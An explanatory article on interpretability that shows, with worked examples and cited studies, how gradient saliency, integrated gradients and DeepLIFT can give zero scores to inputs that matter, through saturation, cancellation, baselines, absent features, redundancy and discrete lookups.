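# Why gradient-based saliency can give zero importance to inputs that matter

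## What a gradient measures, and what it means for an input to matter

A saliency map shows how sensitive a neural network's output is to each part of its input. A neural network is a function built from many simple arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and produces numbers, such as one score for "cat" and another for "dog". The map gives each input number its own score, and people usually display these scores as an image, with larger scores shown brighter. In one of the first versions, which Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman introduced for image classifiers in 2013, the score is a gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a vanishingly small amount. Researchers have since computed such maps for text, weather forecasts and game-playing programs, mostly to find out what a prediction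 depends on.

A zero at a pixel in a saliency map means that very small changes to the pixel's current value have almost no effect on the output. The network may still depend on that pixel, because a large change, such as painting it a different colour, could have any effect on the output. A false zero is a zero or negligible score for an input whose replacement would change the output a great deal.

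If a network's output never depends on an input, then it does not depend on that input near the present image, so the gradient at the present image is zero. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain in *Null importance* that the converses fail: a zero gradient at the image does not imply that the output is independent of the input nearby, and independence nearby does not imply independence everywhere. A non-zero score therefore proves that the output depends on the input, but a zero score does not prove that it is independent.

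### A rate of change at one point

Write the network's output as *f* and its inputs as *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The gradient with respect to *x*ᵢ is what the ratio

(*f* with *x*ᵢ raised by *h*, minus *f* as it is) ÷ *h*

settles to as *h* shrinks towards zero, with all the other inputs held still. Many saliency maps drop the sign and show only the size. Because of the division by *h*, the result is a change in output per unit of change in input, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accordingly defines the saliency map as the answer for infinitesimal changes made to each pixel independently. An ordinary image file cannot even hold such a change. It stores each brightness as one of 256 levels, and a single step from one level to the next is already a coarse stand-in for the infinitesimal one.

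To estimate what a real change would do, one multiplies the gradient by the size of the change. That works well for small changes and can fail completely for large ones. Take the function *f* = *a*² + 3*b*, whose gradient is 2*a* for the input *a* and 3 for the input *b*. For *b* the estimate is exact whatever the size of the change, because *f* is a straight line in *b*. For *a* it goes like this:

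| *a* now | *a* becomes | gradient × change | true change in *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 1 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The last row is a simple example of a false zero. The curve is level at *a* = 0, so the gradient there is exactly zero, but moving *a* to 10 adds 100 to the output.

A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's own value. The product, called gradient times input, estimates how much the output would fall if that input went to zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with money. Let the capital after ten years be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and let someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10,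 so the next dollar belongs in the second investment. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final $115,000 came from the first. Both rankings are right, and they are opposite. (In a network with curves in it, gradient times input is only an estimate, and an input whose value happens to be zero scores zero whatever its gradient.)

### Interventions and causal effects

The direct way to find out whether an input matters is to change it, leave the other inputs alone, and run the network again. This is called an intervention, and the resulting change in the output is its causal effect. The effect is only on the network. Altering a pixel in a chest X-ray may change the network's diagnosis, but not the patient's condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, describes confusing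 attribution with causal effect as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes work.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network as a causal model and define the individual causal effect of setting input *x*ᵢ to a value α as the output after the intervention minus the output before it. If α is the present value plus a small amount ε, the effect divided by ε approaches the gradient as ε shrinks to zero. A gradient is therefore a rescaled individual causal effect for a vanishingly small intervention, while replacing a pixel with grey gives the individual causal effect of a larger one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that in flat regions of the function, both gradients and small perturbations "might falsely point to zero".

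A single intervention can miss a dependence, just as a gradient can. In the table above, changing *a* from 1 to −1 has zero causal effect on the output, although *f* depends on *a*. From here on, an input matters if replacing it with some value that could reasonably occur there would change the output substantially. Showing that an input does not matter therefore requires testing more than one replacement value.

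Some inputs that receive zero importance turn out not to matter when they are changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item, to sort number sequences into two classes. Each of the first three numbers revealed the class. Their own attribution method, which averages over many interventions, gave the third number a score of zero, which looked like a mistake. They then replaced each of the three numbers in turn with random values in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. These interventions showed that the network had learned to do without the third number, so the zero was correct.

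For a function without jumps, the causal effect of moving an input exactly equals the size of the move multiplied by the average gradient along the way. Ancona and colleagues use this relation to compare gradients with occlusion, the method of setting one input at a time to zero. In the table's last row, the gradient 2*a* rises from 0 to 20 as *a* goes from 0 to 10. Its average is 10, and 10 × 10 gives the true effect of 100. A false zero therefore requires either a gradient that is zero at the starting point but substantial somewhere on the way to the replacement value, or a function that jumps.

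### How the chain rule produces a zero

Software computes a network's gradient by combining the local derivatives of its individual steps. A step's local derivative is the rate at which its result changes with its input. An input usually reaches the output along many paths through the network. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for that input equals the product of the local derivatives along each path, summed over all paths. In Ancona and colleagues' version of this sum, each path contributes the product of its connection weights and the slopes of its nonlinear units, and a blocked or missing path contributes zero.

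A network small enough to check by hand shows most of what can happen. Its steps include the ReLU, a very common unit that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so that its local derivative is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Let

*y* = 3 × ReLU(2*x*) − 6 × ReLU(*x* − 4).

The input *x* affects *y* through two units. The first contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the gradient when it is on, and the second contributes −6 when it is on. At *x* = 2 only the first unit is on, so the gradient is 6 and a saliency map would correctly mark *x* as influential.

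At *x* = −1 both units are off, so every path contains a factor of zero. One zero factor makes a path's product zero, however large the other factors are, so the gradient is zero. The output *y* is also 0, but changing *x* to 5 raises it to 24. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four ReLU units whose inputs are 1, 0, −1 and −10. Gradients of 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 reach them from the output side. Only the first unit has a positive input, so only the 0.4 passes through, even though the 1.1 is larger. Saturated units and outputs, which have levelled off, produce zeros and near-zeros in the same way.

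At *x* = 5 both units are on, so neither blocks the gradient. The gradient is zero because the two paths contribute 6 and −6, which cancel. The input still matters, since setting *x* to −1 lowers *y* from 24 to 0. A map of *x* alone cannot distinguish this case from the blocked one, but inspecting the two paths separately would show the difference.

The remaining two sources require a larger network. A product of many small factors can be tiny even when none of them is zero. For example, six factors of 0.1 multiply to one millionth. The resulting low score is right if the factors stay small for every value the input could take, because then no replacement will change the output much, but it is a false zero if they are small only near the current value.

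Finally, there may be no differentiable path from the input to the output. Rounding a number, comparing it with a threshold, and using it as an address to look up a stored value can all make the output jump. The graph of a rounding step, for example, is a staircase, with a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jumps, where no derivative exists. Checking the gradient at thousands of different inputs doesn't solve this problem, because it can be zero at all of them even when the input affects the output. For a function without jumps, that many zeros would be strong evidence that the input doesn't matter, since a gradient of zero everywhere means that the function is constant in that input. Raskutti and colleagues need a continuity condition to get this result, and a staircase violates it.

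### Zero, nearly zero and no answer

A dark patch on a saliency map can represent an exact zero, a very small number, or a missing gradient. An exact zero comes from a blocked path or a perfect cancellation. A very small number still carries information, since it has a sign and can be compared with other small numbers, although in 32-bit arithmetic a product smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵ becomes an exact zero. The third case depends on how the software treats each operation. In PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, rounding has a gradient of exactly zero by definition, but finding the position of the largest of several numbers yields an integer, and PyTorch attaches no gradients to integers. If an input reaches the output only through such a step, asking for its gradient produces an error or the empty value "None". This is the least misleading of the three results, because the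 user can see that nothing was measured. However, an option in PyTorch fills in zeros for the missing gradients, and a plotting script can easily do the same.

Plotting can also make zeros in a saliency map misleading. To compare methods on handwritten digits, Raskutti and colleagues shifted and rescaled each map to have mean zero and variance one. This is a reasonable way to put different methods on one colour scale, but a plotted zero then marks a pixel with an average score for that map, whatever its gradient was. Any argument based on a zero therefore needs the values from before the rescaling.

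### What the gradient gets right

The gradient correctly measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and sometimes that is what people want to know. Weather forecasters, for example, have long calculated how a forecast quantity responds to small changes in the starting conditions, which they call adjoint sensitivity. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that a saliency map is the same quantity computed for a neural network. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaos whose states trace out a butterfly shape with two lobes. The saliency scores were low on the lobes and high in the region between them, where a small nudge can send the system to the other side, so the map is the right one for anyone worried about measurement error.

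The saliency map is the wrong one for finding out what the forecast depends on. In this system the starting state completely determines the forecast, both on the lobes and between them, so a low score on the lobes cannot mean that the inputs are irrelevant. Gradient times input, by contrast, was low for two of the three variables near the centre, close to where saliency peaked, because those variables are near zero there. Across all the points that Higgs and colleagues sampled, the signed scores from saliency and from gradient-times-input-type methods were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02.

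*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input changes the output, from saliency, which is the effect each input word had on a particular prediction. By these definitions, the plain gradient measures sensitivity, so the classic "saliency map" is misnamed. The distinction is useful, and most errors in interpreting zero scores come from ignoring it. However, it doesn't prevent inputs that matter from getting zero scores. Bastings and Filippova count gradient times input as a measure of saliency, and that product is also zero when the gradient is zero.

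Which of two inputs matters more depends on the change being considered. Chattopadhyay and colleagues discuss the function *x*₁ × *x*₂ when *x*₁ is 5 and *x*₂ is 1,000. The gradient is 1,000 for *x*₁ and 5 for *x*₂, and they object that "in reality" *x*₂ contributes more. That is hard to defend, because adding 1 to *x*₁ does add 1,000 to the output, and setting either input to zero removes the entire output of 5,000, so by that second test they matter equally. The gradients are correct as rates of change, and the mistake is to read them as each input's share of the credit for the output.

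The other argument for gradients is that they take less computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for every input at once, while erasing the words of a text one at a time takes a new run for each word. Ancona and colleagues mention perturbation methods that need hours for a single image. A common practice, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes for language models, is therefore to screen with gradients and save the slower interventions for whatever scores high. False zeros do the most damage here, because an input that the screen drops is never given the test that would have revealed the mistake. The same risk applies to a network's internal parts. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that some components of transformers, the design behind most language models, had low gradients but were causally essential.

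## Saturated units, confident outputs and inputs equal to zero

Many false zeros come from functions that rise and then level off. One example is *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises linearly from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1. Beyond that point the ReLU outputs 0, so *f* stays at 1. The gradient at *x* = 2 is therefore 0, even though moving *x* back to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

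*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function to show that gradients violate an axiom called Sensitivity. If an input and a baseline (a reference input such as a black image) differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, the axiom requires that feature to get a non-zero score. Here the output is 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the input *x* = 2, but the gradient still gives *x* a score of zero. Gradients do satisfy a companion axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

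Smooth functions level off too, but their gradients shrink without reaching zero. For *f*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−5*x*) the numbers are:

| *x* | output | gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 |

At *x* = 1, the gradient predicts that setting *x* to 0 would lower the output by 0.034. The true drop is 0.993, about 29 times as much. The gradient still satisfies the Sensitivity axiom here, because 0.034 is not zero. The axiom is a weak test because a method can pass it while being wrong by any factor. On a map that scales its colours to the largest score, an input that scores 0.034 still looks black if its neighbour scores 5.

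### Logit or probability

The last step of most classifiers has exactly this levelling-off shape. A network that answers a yes-or-no question computes a logit *z*, its raw score, and turns it into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) with a function called the sigmoid. The slope of the sigmoid is *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, and about 0.0001 when *p* is 0.9999. Every path from every pixel to the probability runs through this one step, so by the chain rule the same factor multiplies every score on the map. A pixel with a gradient of 2 on the logit has a gradient of 0.0002 on the probability if the network is 99.99% sure. In 32-bit arithmetic *p* rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, and then the whole map is exactly zero. (Attention weights and the gates of memory units level off in the same way, and later sections deal with them.)

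Some of these tiny scores are correct. At *p* = 0.9999, the logit is about 9.2. If replacing a pixel lowers the logit by 2, the probability falls only to 0.9993, so a score near zero describes that pixel well. But if replacing a larger region lowers the logit by 12, the probability drops to about 0.06, so the near-zero scores across that region are misleading.

With more than two classes, the softmax replaces the sigmoid and divides a total probability of 1 among the classes. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) gives its gradient. Rearranged, the gradient of a class's probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times a difference: the gradient of the class's own logit minus the average of the rival logits' gradients, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. With two classes, a saliency map of the probability is therefore a map of the difference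 between the two logits, with every pixel scaled by the same factor. The ranking of the pixels is unchanged, and scaling the map back up restores it unless the values have already rounded to zero.

With a thousand classes, the choice between logit and probability also changes the pattern of the saliency map. A pixel that raises every logit by the same amount scores high on a logit map, although it doesn't change any probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, still prefer the logit, and propose subtracting each input's average contribution over all classes to correct for this. They prefer it because an input's contribution to the probability can shrink when the input grows. Suppose *z* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, with both inputs starting from 0. With *x*₁ = 50 and *x*₂ = 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost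 1 and *x*₁ gets all of the 0.5. With both inputs at 100, the probability is again almost 1 and each input gets only 0.25, even though *x*₁ has doubled. Using the logarithm of the probability, as is common for language models, doesn't avoid saturation either, since its slope with respect to the logit is 1 − *p*.

The logit is the safer choice for finding neglected inputs, but it can still miss some because logits can level off too.

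### Saturation in image classifiers

Raskutti and colleagues looked for the effect in a small image network that reads handwritten digits. They took the five images of the digit 0 to which the network gave the highest probability of being a 0, and the five to which it gave the lowest. For the correctly classified images, the saliency maps and the maps of gradient times input were both close to zero. Raskutti and colleagues attribute this to saturation in the final layer. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between a baseline and the image, still produced clear maps. Because the test used only ten images of one digit, picked from the extremes of confidence, it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

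Shrikumar and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion about the same kind of digits. They erased up to 157 pixels from an image, choosing those that a method ranked as most favourable to the original digit over a target digit, and measured how far the network's output shifted towards the target. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which they took as a sign that saturation is uncommon on such data. The two results may not conflict, because the erasing test uses only the order of the pixels, and a confident sigmoid can shrink all the scores without changing that order. They also recommend working with logits, which avoids the shrinkage from the last step.

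Larger networks saturate before the final softmax. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and scaled each one from black to full brightness while recording the outputs of GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier. The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, in most cases at about a fifth of full brightness. The logits, which are the inputs to the softmax, levelled off too. For one photograph, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994, the largest gradients were in the background to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.997, so the prediction did not need them.

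They suggest that training causes this, because gradients for an important feature are large while the network is learning it and fade once the input is far from any decision boundary. They didn't test the idea, but if it is right, false zeros should be most common for the features a network has learned best.

Miglani and colleagues repeated the scaling experiment with Inception-v3, a later network, starting from a grey image. For a photograph of a harvester, nearly all of the rise in the logit came in the first third of the path from grey to the photograph, and the logit then stayed almost constant. On average, Inception-v3 reached 90% of the total change in the logit 28% of the way along the path, compared with 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19, two other standard classifiers.

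The logit's pixel gradients stayed well above zero in magnitude throughout the flat stretch, so the gradient map at the photograph wasn't dark. A flat logit along this path only means that the gradients, each multiplied by its pixel's distance from grey, sum to roughly zero. Thousands of positive and negative terms can cancel in this way without any of them being small. An image classifier that has levelled off can therefore produce two kinds of bad map. The probability map fades towards zero, as it did for the reflex camera, where the average gradient was nearly zero at full brightness, while the logit map stays bright but much of it is noise.

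### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients is the best-known repair for saturation. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to its actual value *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the first example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the difference between the input and the baseline gives 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. For 1 − exp(−5*x*), the same calculation from 0 to 1 gives 0.993.

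This agreement follows from a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), provided that the function has no jumps. Completeness implies the Sensitivity axiom, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the entire change in output.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found in their 2017 paper that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in output. For 1 − exp(−5*x*), their formula gives 0.77 with ten steps instead of 0.993, because the first step skips much of the steep part. With a hundred steps it gives 0.97.

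DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, achieves a similar effect with a single backward pass. It runs the network on a reference input and on the actual input, and records how much each unit's value differs between the two. Its Rescale rule then replaces the unit's slope in the chain rule with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the first example, the value entering the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the value leaving it goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore −1/−2 = ½, whereas the slope at the actual input is 0. The two minus signs elsewhere in the formula cancel, so the multiplier for *x* is also ½. Multiplying it by the change in *x*, which is 2, gives 1, the same answer as before.

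The drawback is that the score can depend on how someone has wired the network. Two networks from the 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues give identical outputs for all inputs:

- ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁) − 1 − ReLU(*x*₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) − ReLU(*x*₂))

With *x*₁ = 3, *x*₂ = 1 and a reference of zeros, the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the function as a whole.

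However, the flat stretch also causes a problem for integrated gradients. Miglani and colleagues split the integral at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its change. For Inception-v3, the scores from the second part were on average about 2.5 times as large in total size as those from the first, even though the second part accounts for only the last 10% of the change. They then deleted pixels in order of score, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the gap between the two curves of falling output. A wider gap means a better ranking. The gap was 0.284 for the first part alone, 0.249 for the full method and 0.157 for the second part. They recommend checking the output along the path and, if most of it is flat, comparing the full result with that of the first part. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) identifies the same problem. In one of its examples, the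 gradients at α = 0.02 alone were enough for a very good map.

### Paths that stay flat

The path used by integrated gradients can also lie entirely where the function is flat. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with *f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2), the input (0, 0) and the baseline (−1, −1). The ReLU is off along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives both inputs zero. But raising *x*₁ to 2.1 would give an output of 0.1. The paper presents this as a failure of integrated gradients and a reason to add second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes.

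The example shows that (−1, −1) is a poor baseline for this question, not that integrated gradients is flawed. The method divides up the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the input. Both outputs are 0 here, so completeness requires the scores to sum to zero. With the baseline (5, 0), where the output is 3, the method gives *x*₁ a score of −3, attributing the entire drop in output to the low value of *x*₁.

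Second derivatives would not have helped either, because when a ReLU is off, its first and second derivatives are both zero. Pramanik and colleagues also mention the softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose gradient is nearly zero for very negative inputs. At −10 its slope is 0.000045, and its second derivative is just as small. Moving from −10 to 5 raises the output by about 5, but an estimate that uses both derivatives predicts a rise of 0.006. When the slope is near zero, the second derivative helps only if the function curves noticeably at that point, as *a*² does at *a* = 0, where the slope is zero and the second derivative is 2.

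HETA may still be a good method. On GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, it scored 10.3 against 1.87 for integrated gradients in a test of whether perturbing an input according to the method's scores shifts the model's output. But besides using second derivatives and a measure of information flow, HETA intervenes on the input by masking each word and running the model again. Some of its advantage could come from this step, which doesn't use gradients.

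Shrikumar and colleagues and Sundararajan and colleagues both discuss a more damaging example for integrated gradients, the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂). Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight path between them, *x*₁ is always the smaller of the two, so the output equals *x*₁. Integrated gradients therefore gives *x*₁ a score of 1 and *x*₂ a score of 0. But setting *x*₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so integrated gradients still produces a false zero here. This doesn't violate its axioms, because the scores add up to 1 as required and Sensitivity doesn't apply when the input and the baseline differ in two features. In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compare this result with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value. The Shapley value gives each input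 ½, and they call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". But if the goal is to find inputs with a causal effect, the zero for *x*₂ is wrong.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule fails here too, so Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives ½ to each input. They tested it on simulated DNA, using a network whose tasks included detecting whether a 200-letter sequence contained both of two short patterns, which is close to taking a minimum. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule all sometimes gave one of the patterns a score of zero or less when both were clearly present, but RevealCancel never did in that test.

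### Inputs that equal the baseline

The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, the difference between an input and its baseline value. An input equal to its baseline value therefore scores zero, however the network uses it. Gradient times input also gives a score of zero to any input that is zero, because it implicitly uses a baseline of zeros.

For images, the usual baseline is black, so black pixels always score zero. Among the handwritten digits, a 0 is recognizable partly by its empty middle, and filling that in could well change the model's answer. With a black baseline, integrated gradients still gives the black pixels there a score of zero, no matter how many steps it uses or how well it avoids saturation.

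Integrated gradients can fix false zeros caused by saturation, but it can also give zero to an input that matters when the plain gradient does not. Suppose the evidence for the digit 0 is ReLU(1 − *c*), where *c* is the brightness of the centre. At *c* = 0 the gradient is −1, which correctly shows that brightening the centre would reduce the evidence. Gradient times input is 0, and so is integrated gradients from a black baseline, *c* = 0. From a white baseline, *c* = 1, integrated gradients gives a score of 1.

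Changing the baseline changes which inputs automatically score zero. Grey pixels score zero with a grey baseline, and smooth areas score zero with a blurred copy of the photograph, because blurring leaves them unchanged. *IG2* (2024) gives a toy example in which the gradient and integrated gradients both give a feature zero, while another baseline and a curved path give it a non-zero score. Averaging over many baselines prevents any single input value from always scoring zero. For real DNA problems, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest averaging the results over several shuffled copies of the original sequence, or using the typical frequency of each letter as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average of the data, random training examples and blurred images among the common choices, and want every study to report which one it used. Readers need at least this information to tell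 whether a zero was automatic.

### Evidence by absence

A network can use the fact that something is missing, as with the empty middle of a 0. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a connection with a negative weight from a detector for the concept, and another source of activation that keeps the unit active when the detector is inactive.

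A two-input example shows why the usual saliency maps miss the importance of absent green. Let the score for "no green here" be ReLU(*r*) − 4 × ReLU(*g* − 0.2), with red *r* = 1 and green *g* = 0. The score is 1. The green detector is off, so the gradient for *g* is 0. Integrated gradients also gives *g* 0, because *g* equals its value in the black baseline, and attributes the whole score to red. Yet setting *g* to 1 lowers the score to −2.2.

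Hesse and colleagues trained a small network on a task of this kind, in which images belonged to one class if they contained a green pixel and to the other if they didn't. The trained weights had this structure, with a positive connection from the red and blue detector and a negative one from the green detector. For images without green, integrated gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which don't indicate the class because both classes contained equal numbers of them. Hesse and colleagues found the same gap in a hand-built motion detector that responds to movement to the right only if nothing moves to the left.

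Their remedy is to compute the map for a class on images from *other* classes. An image that contains green then gets a negative score for the "no green" class. In the formula above, integrated gradients gives −3.2 at *g* = 1. This method requires more maps, as well as images that contain the missing feature.

Hesse and colleagues tested whether ordinary image classifiers do this. For each channel in a network's final layer, they took the hundred images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. The patches were either random or came from images that activated the channel least.

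| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The suppression is large in the first two networks, and the comparison with random patches shows that it depends on which patch is pasted in. It is much weaker in the third, a vision transformer. The strongest suppressors of channels that respond to one breed of dog often include patches of a similar breed, which makes sense if the network has to tell the two breeds apart.

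It is hard to call all of these false zeros, because almost any patch of sky could become important if someone pasted a dog into it, and a map that highlighted every such patch would be useless. Whether a zero is an error depends on which replacements for the input are reasonable. That is a matter of judgement for the corner of a photograph, but it is much easier to decide for the centre of a handwritten digit, because ink does occur there.

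Hesse and colleagues showed the practical risk more clearly by training a network on skin lesion images in which every benign image had a coloured patch and no malignant image did. The network relied on the patch almost completely, and its accuracy was 2% when they put the patches on the malignant images instead. An existing remedy penalises the network during training if the attribution map for the benign score falls on the patch. This cut the share of attribution inside the patch from 40% to 8%, so the network seemed to be ignoring the patch. But it still recognised only 17% of malignant images with a patch, compared with 88% without one, because it continued to treat the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

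Penalising the malignant score's attribution on benign images as well raised accuracy on malignant images with an added patch from 17% to 43%. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, matching a network trained on unbiased data. Adding a patch still cut accuracy on malignant images from 88% to 43%, which suggests that some bias remains, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that it is gone.

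### Redundant inputs

In the examples so far, changing one input was enough to show that its zero gradient was misleading, but this doesn't work when inputs are redundant. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example *y* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), which is the first function of this section with its input split in two. Each input lies between 0 and 1. When both are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

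Neither input matters on its own by the definition in the previous section, so both zeros are correct. But people wrongly conclude from them that the network would do just as well without both inputs. Removing the inputs one after the other doesn't show how much each contributes either, because the whole effect appears to come from whichever is removed second. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both give each input ½, which is more informative than the gradient or the single intervention.

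Methods that retrain the model can also assign little importance to redundant inputs. Raskutti and colleagues simulated data in which the important features came in nearly identical pairs, and the outcome depended on the average of each pair. One method they tried leaves out a feature, fits a new model and measures how much worse it predicts. It gave hardly any importance to any of the paired features, because the new model could always use the other feature in the pair. Integrated gradients, applied to the true function, gave high scores to both features in each pair. Retraining tests whether the outcome can be predicted without measuring a feature, while integrated gradients tests whether a given function uses it.

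The direct solution is to change inputs in groups, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and redundancy in a photograph involves far more than two pixels at a time. Covering a whole patch handles the most common kind of redundancy, where neighbouring pixels carry the same information. It misses redundancy between distant parts, such as the two ears of a cat, unless someone thinks to cover both.

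## Table lookups, thresholds and word choices

An input can also control the output completely through a jump, with a gradient of zero at almost every point. The simplest example is a lookup, a step that uses one value as an address and returns the number at that address. Take this table:

| Address | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored number | 10 | 40 | 20 | 90 |

At address 1 the lookup returns 40. One can write the same read as ordinary arithmetic with a one-hot vector, a list that has a 1 at the chosen address and a 0 everywhere else:

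0 × 10 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 20 + 0 × 90 = 40

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) build memory reads this way in a software copy of the Atari 2600 game console, which they wrote to let gradients pass through it.

In this form the gradient for each stored number is the factor in front of it, so the four scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0. These scores hold for changes of any size. Raising the 40 by 5 raises the result by 5, and changing the 90 does nothing as long as the address stays at 1. The address gets no score, even though moving it from 1 to 3 changes the result from 40 to 90. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but there is no cell 1.001, and the one-hot vector jumps straight from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1).

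Programs often store indices and the values they look up in the same memory. Suppose a game stores the current level in one byte and uses it to look up the enemies' speed in a table. A saliency map for the speed assigns all the importance to the table entry and none to the level, although of the two, only the level changes during play.

The one-hot form also has a gradient with respect to the entries of the one-hot vector, and that gradient is the table itself (10, 40, 20, 90). Subtracting the entry for address 1 from the entry for address 3 gives 50, the exact effect of moving the address from 1 to 3. The result is exact only because nothing nonlinear comes after the lookup, but researchers use the same subtraction to estimate the effect of swapping one word for another.

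### Rounding, branches and picking the largest

Several other common steps have the same structure, with an input that decides which result comes out but has no slope.

| Step | Result now | Change that alters the result | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round *x* | 3.2 gives 3 | *x* reaches 3.5 | 0 |
| Test whether *x* > 0 | 1 gives "yes" | *x* falls below 0 | 0 or none |
| If *x* > 0 return *a*, otherwise *b*² | with *x* = 1, returns *a* | *x* falls below 0 | 0 or none for *x* |
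| Argmax (position of the largest) of 3, 7, 5 | position 2 | the 5 rises past 7 | 0 or none |
| Sum of the two largest of 3, 7, 5 | 12 | the 3 rises past 5 | 1 for the 7 and the 5, 0 for the 3 |

Depending on the software, a user may see a zero, an error or nothing. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* works through the branch in the third row with *a* and *b* both set to 2. At *x* = 1 the result is 2, and the library returns a gradient of 1 for *a* and "None" for both *b* and *x*. Although both of those gradients are None, changing *b* has no effect on the result while *x* is positive, whereas changing *x* to −1 changes the result from 2 to 4.

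TensorFlow also returns None for calculations that pass through integers, and for those done partly outside the library, even if every step is smooth. It raises an error when a step works on decimal numbers but has no programmed gradient, as with its function for adjusting an image's contrast. Like PyTorch, it has an option that replaces None with zeros.

Gradients from JAX, another Google library, are the easiest to misread. Mikulik and Hessel's *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX* shows that rounding 3.2 gives a gradient of 0.0. JAX also returns 0.0 for an input that has no link to the output, so a zero in a saliency map can come from either a flat step or an irrelevant input.

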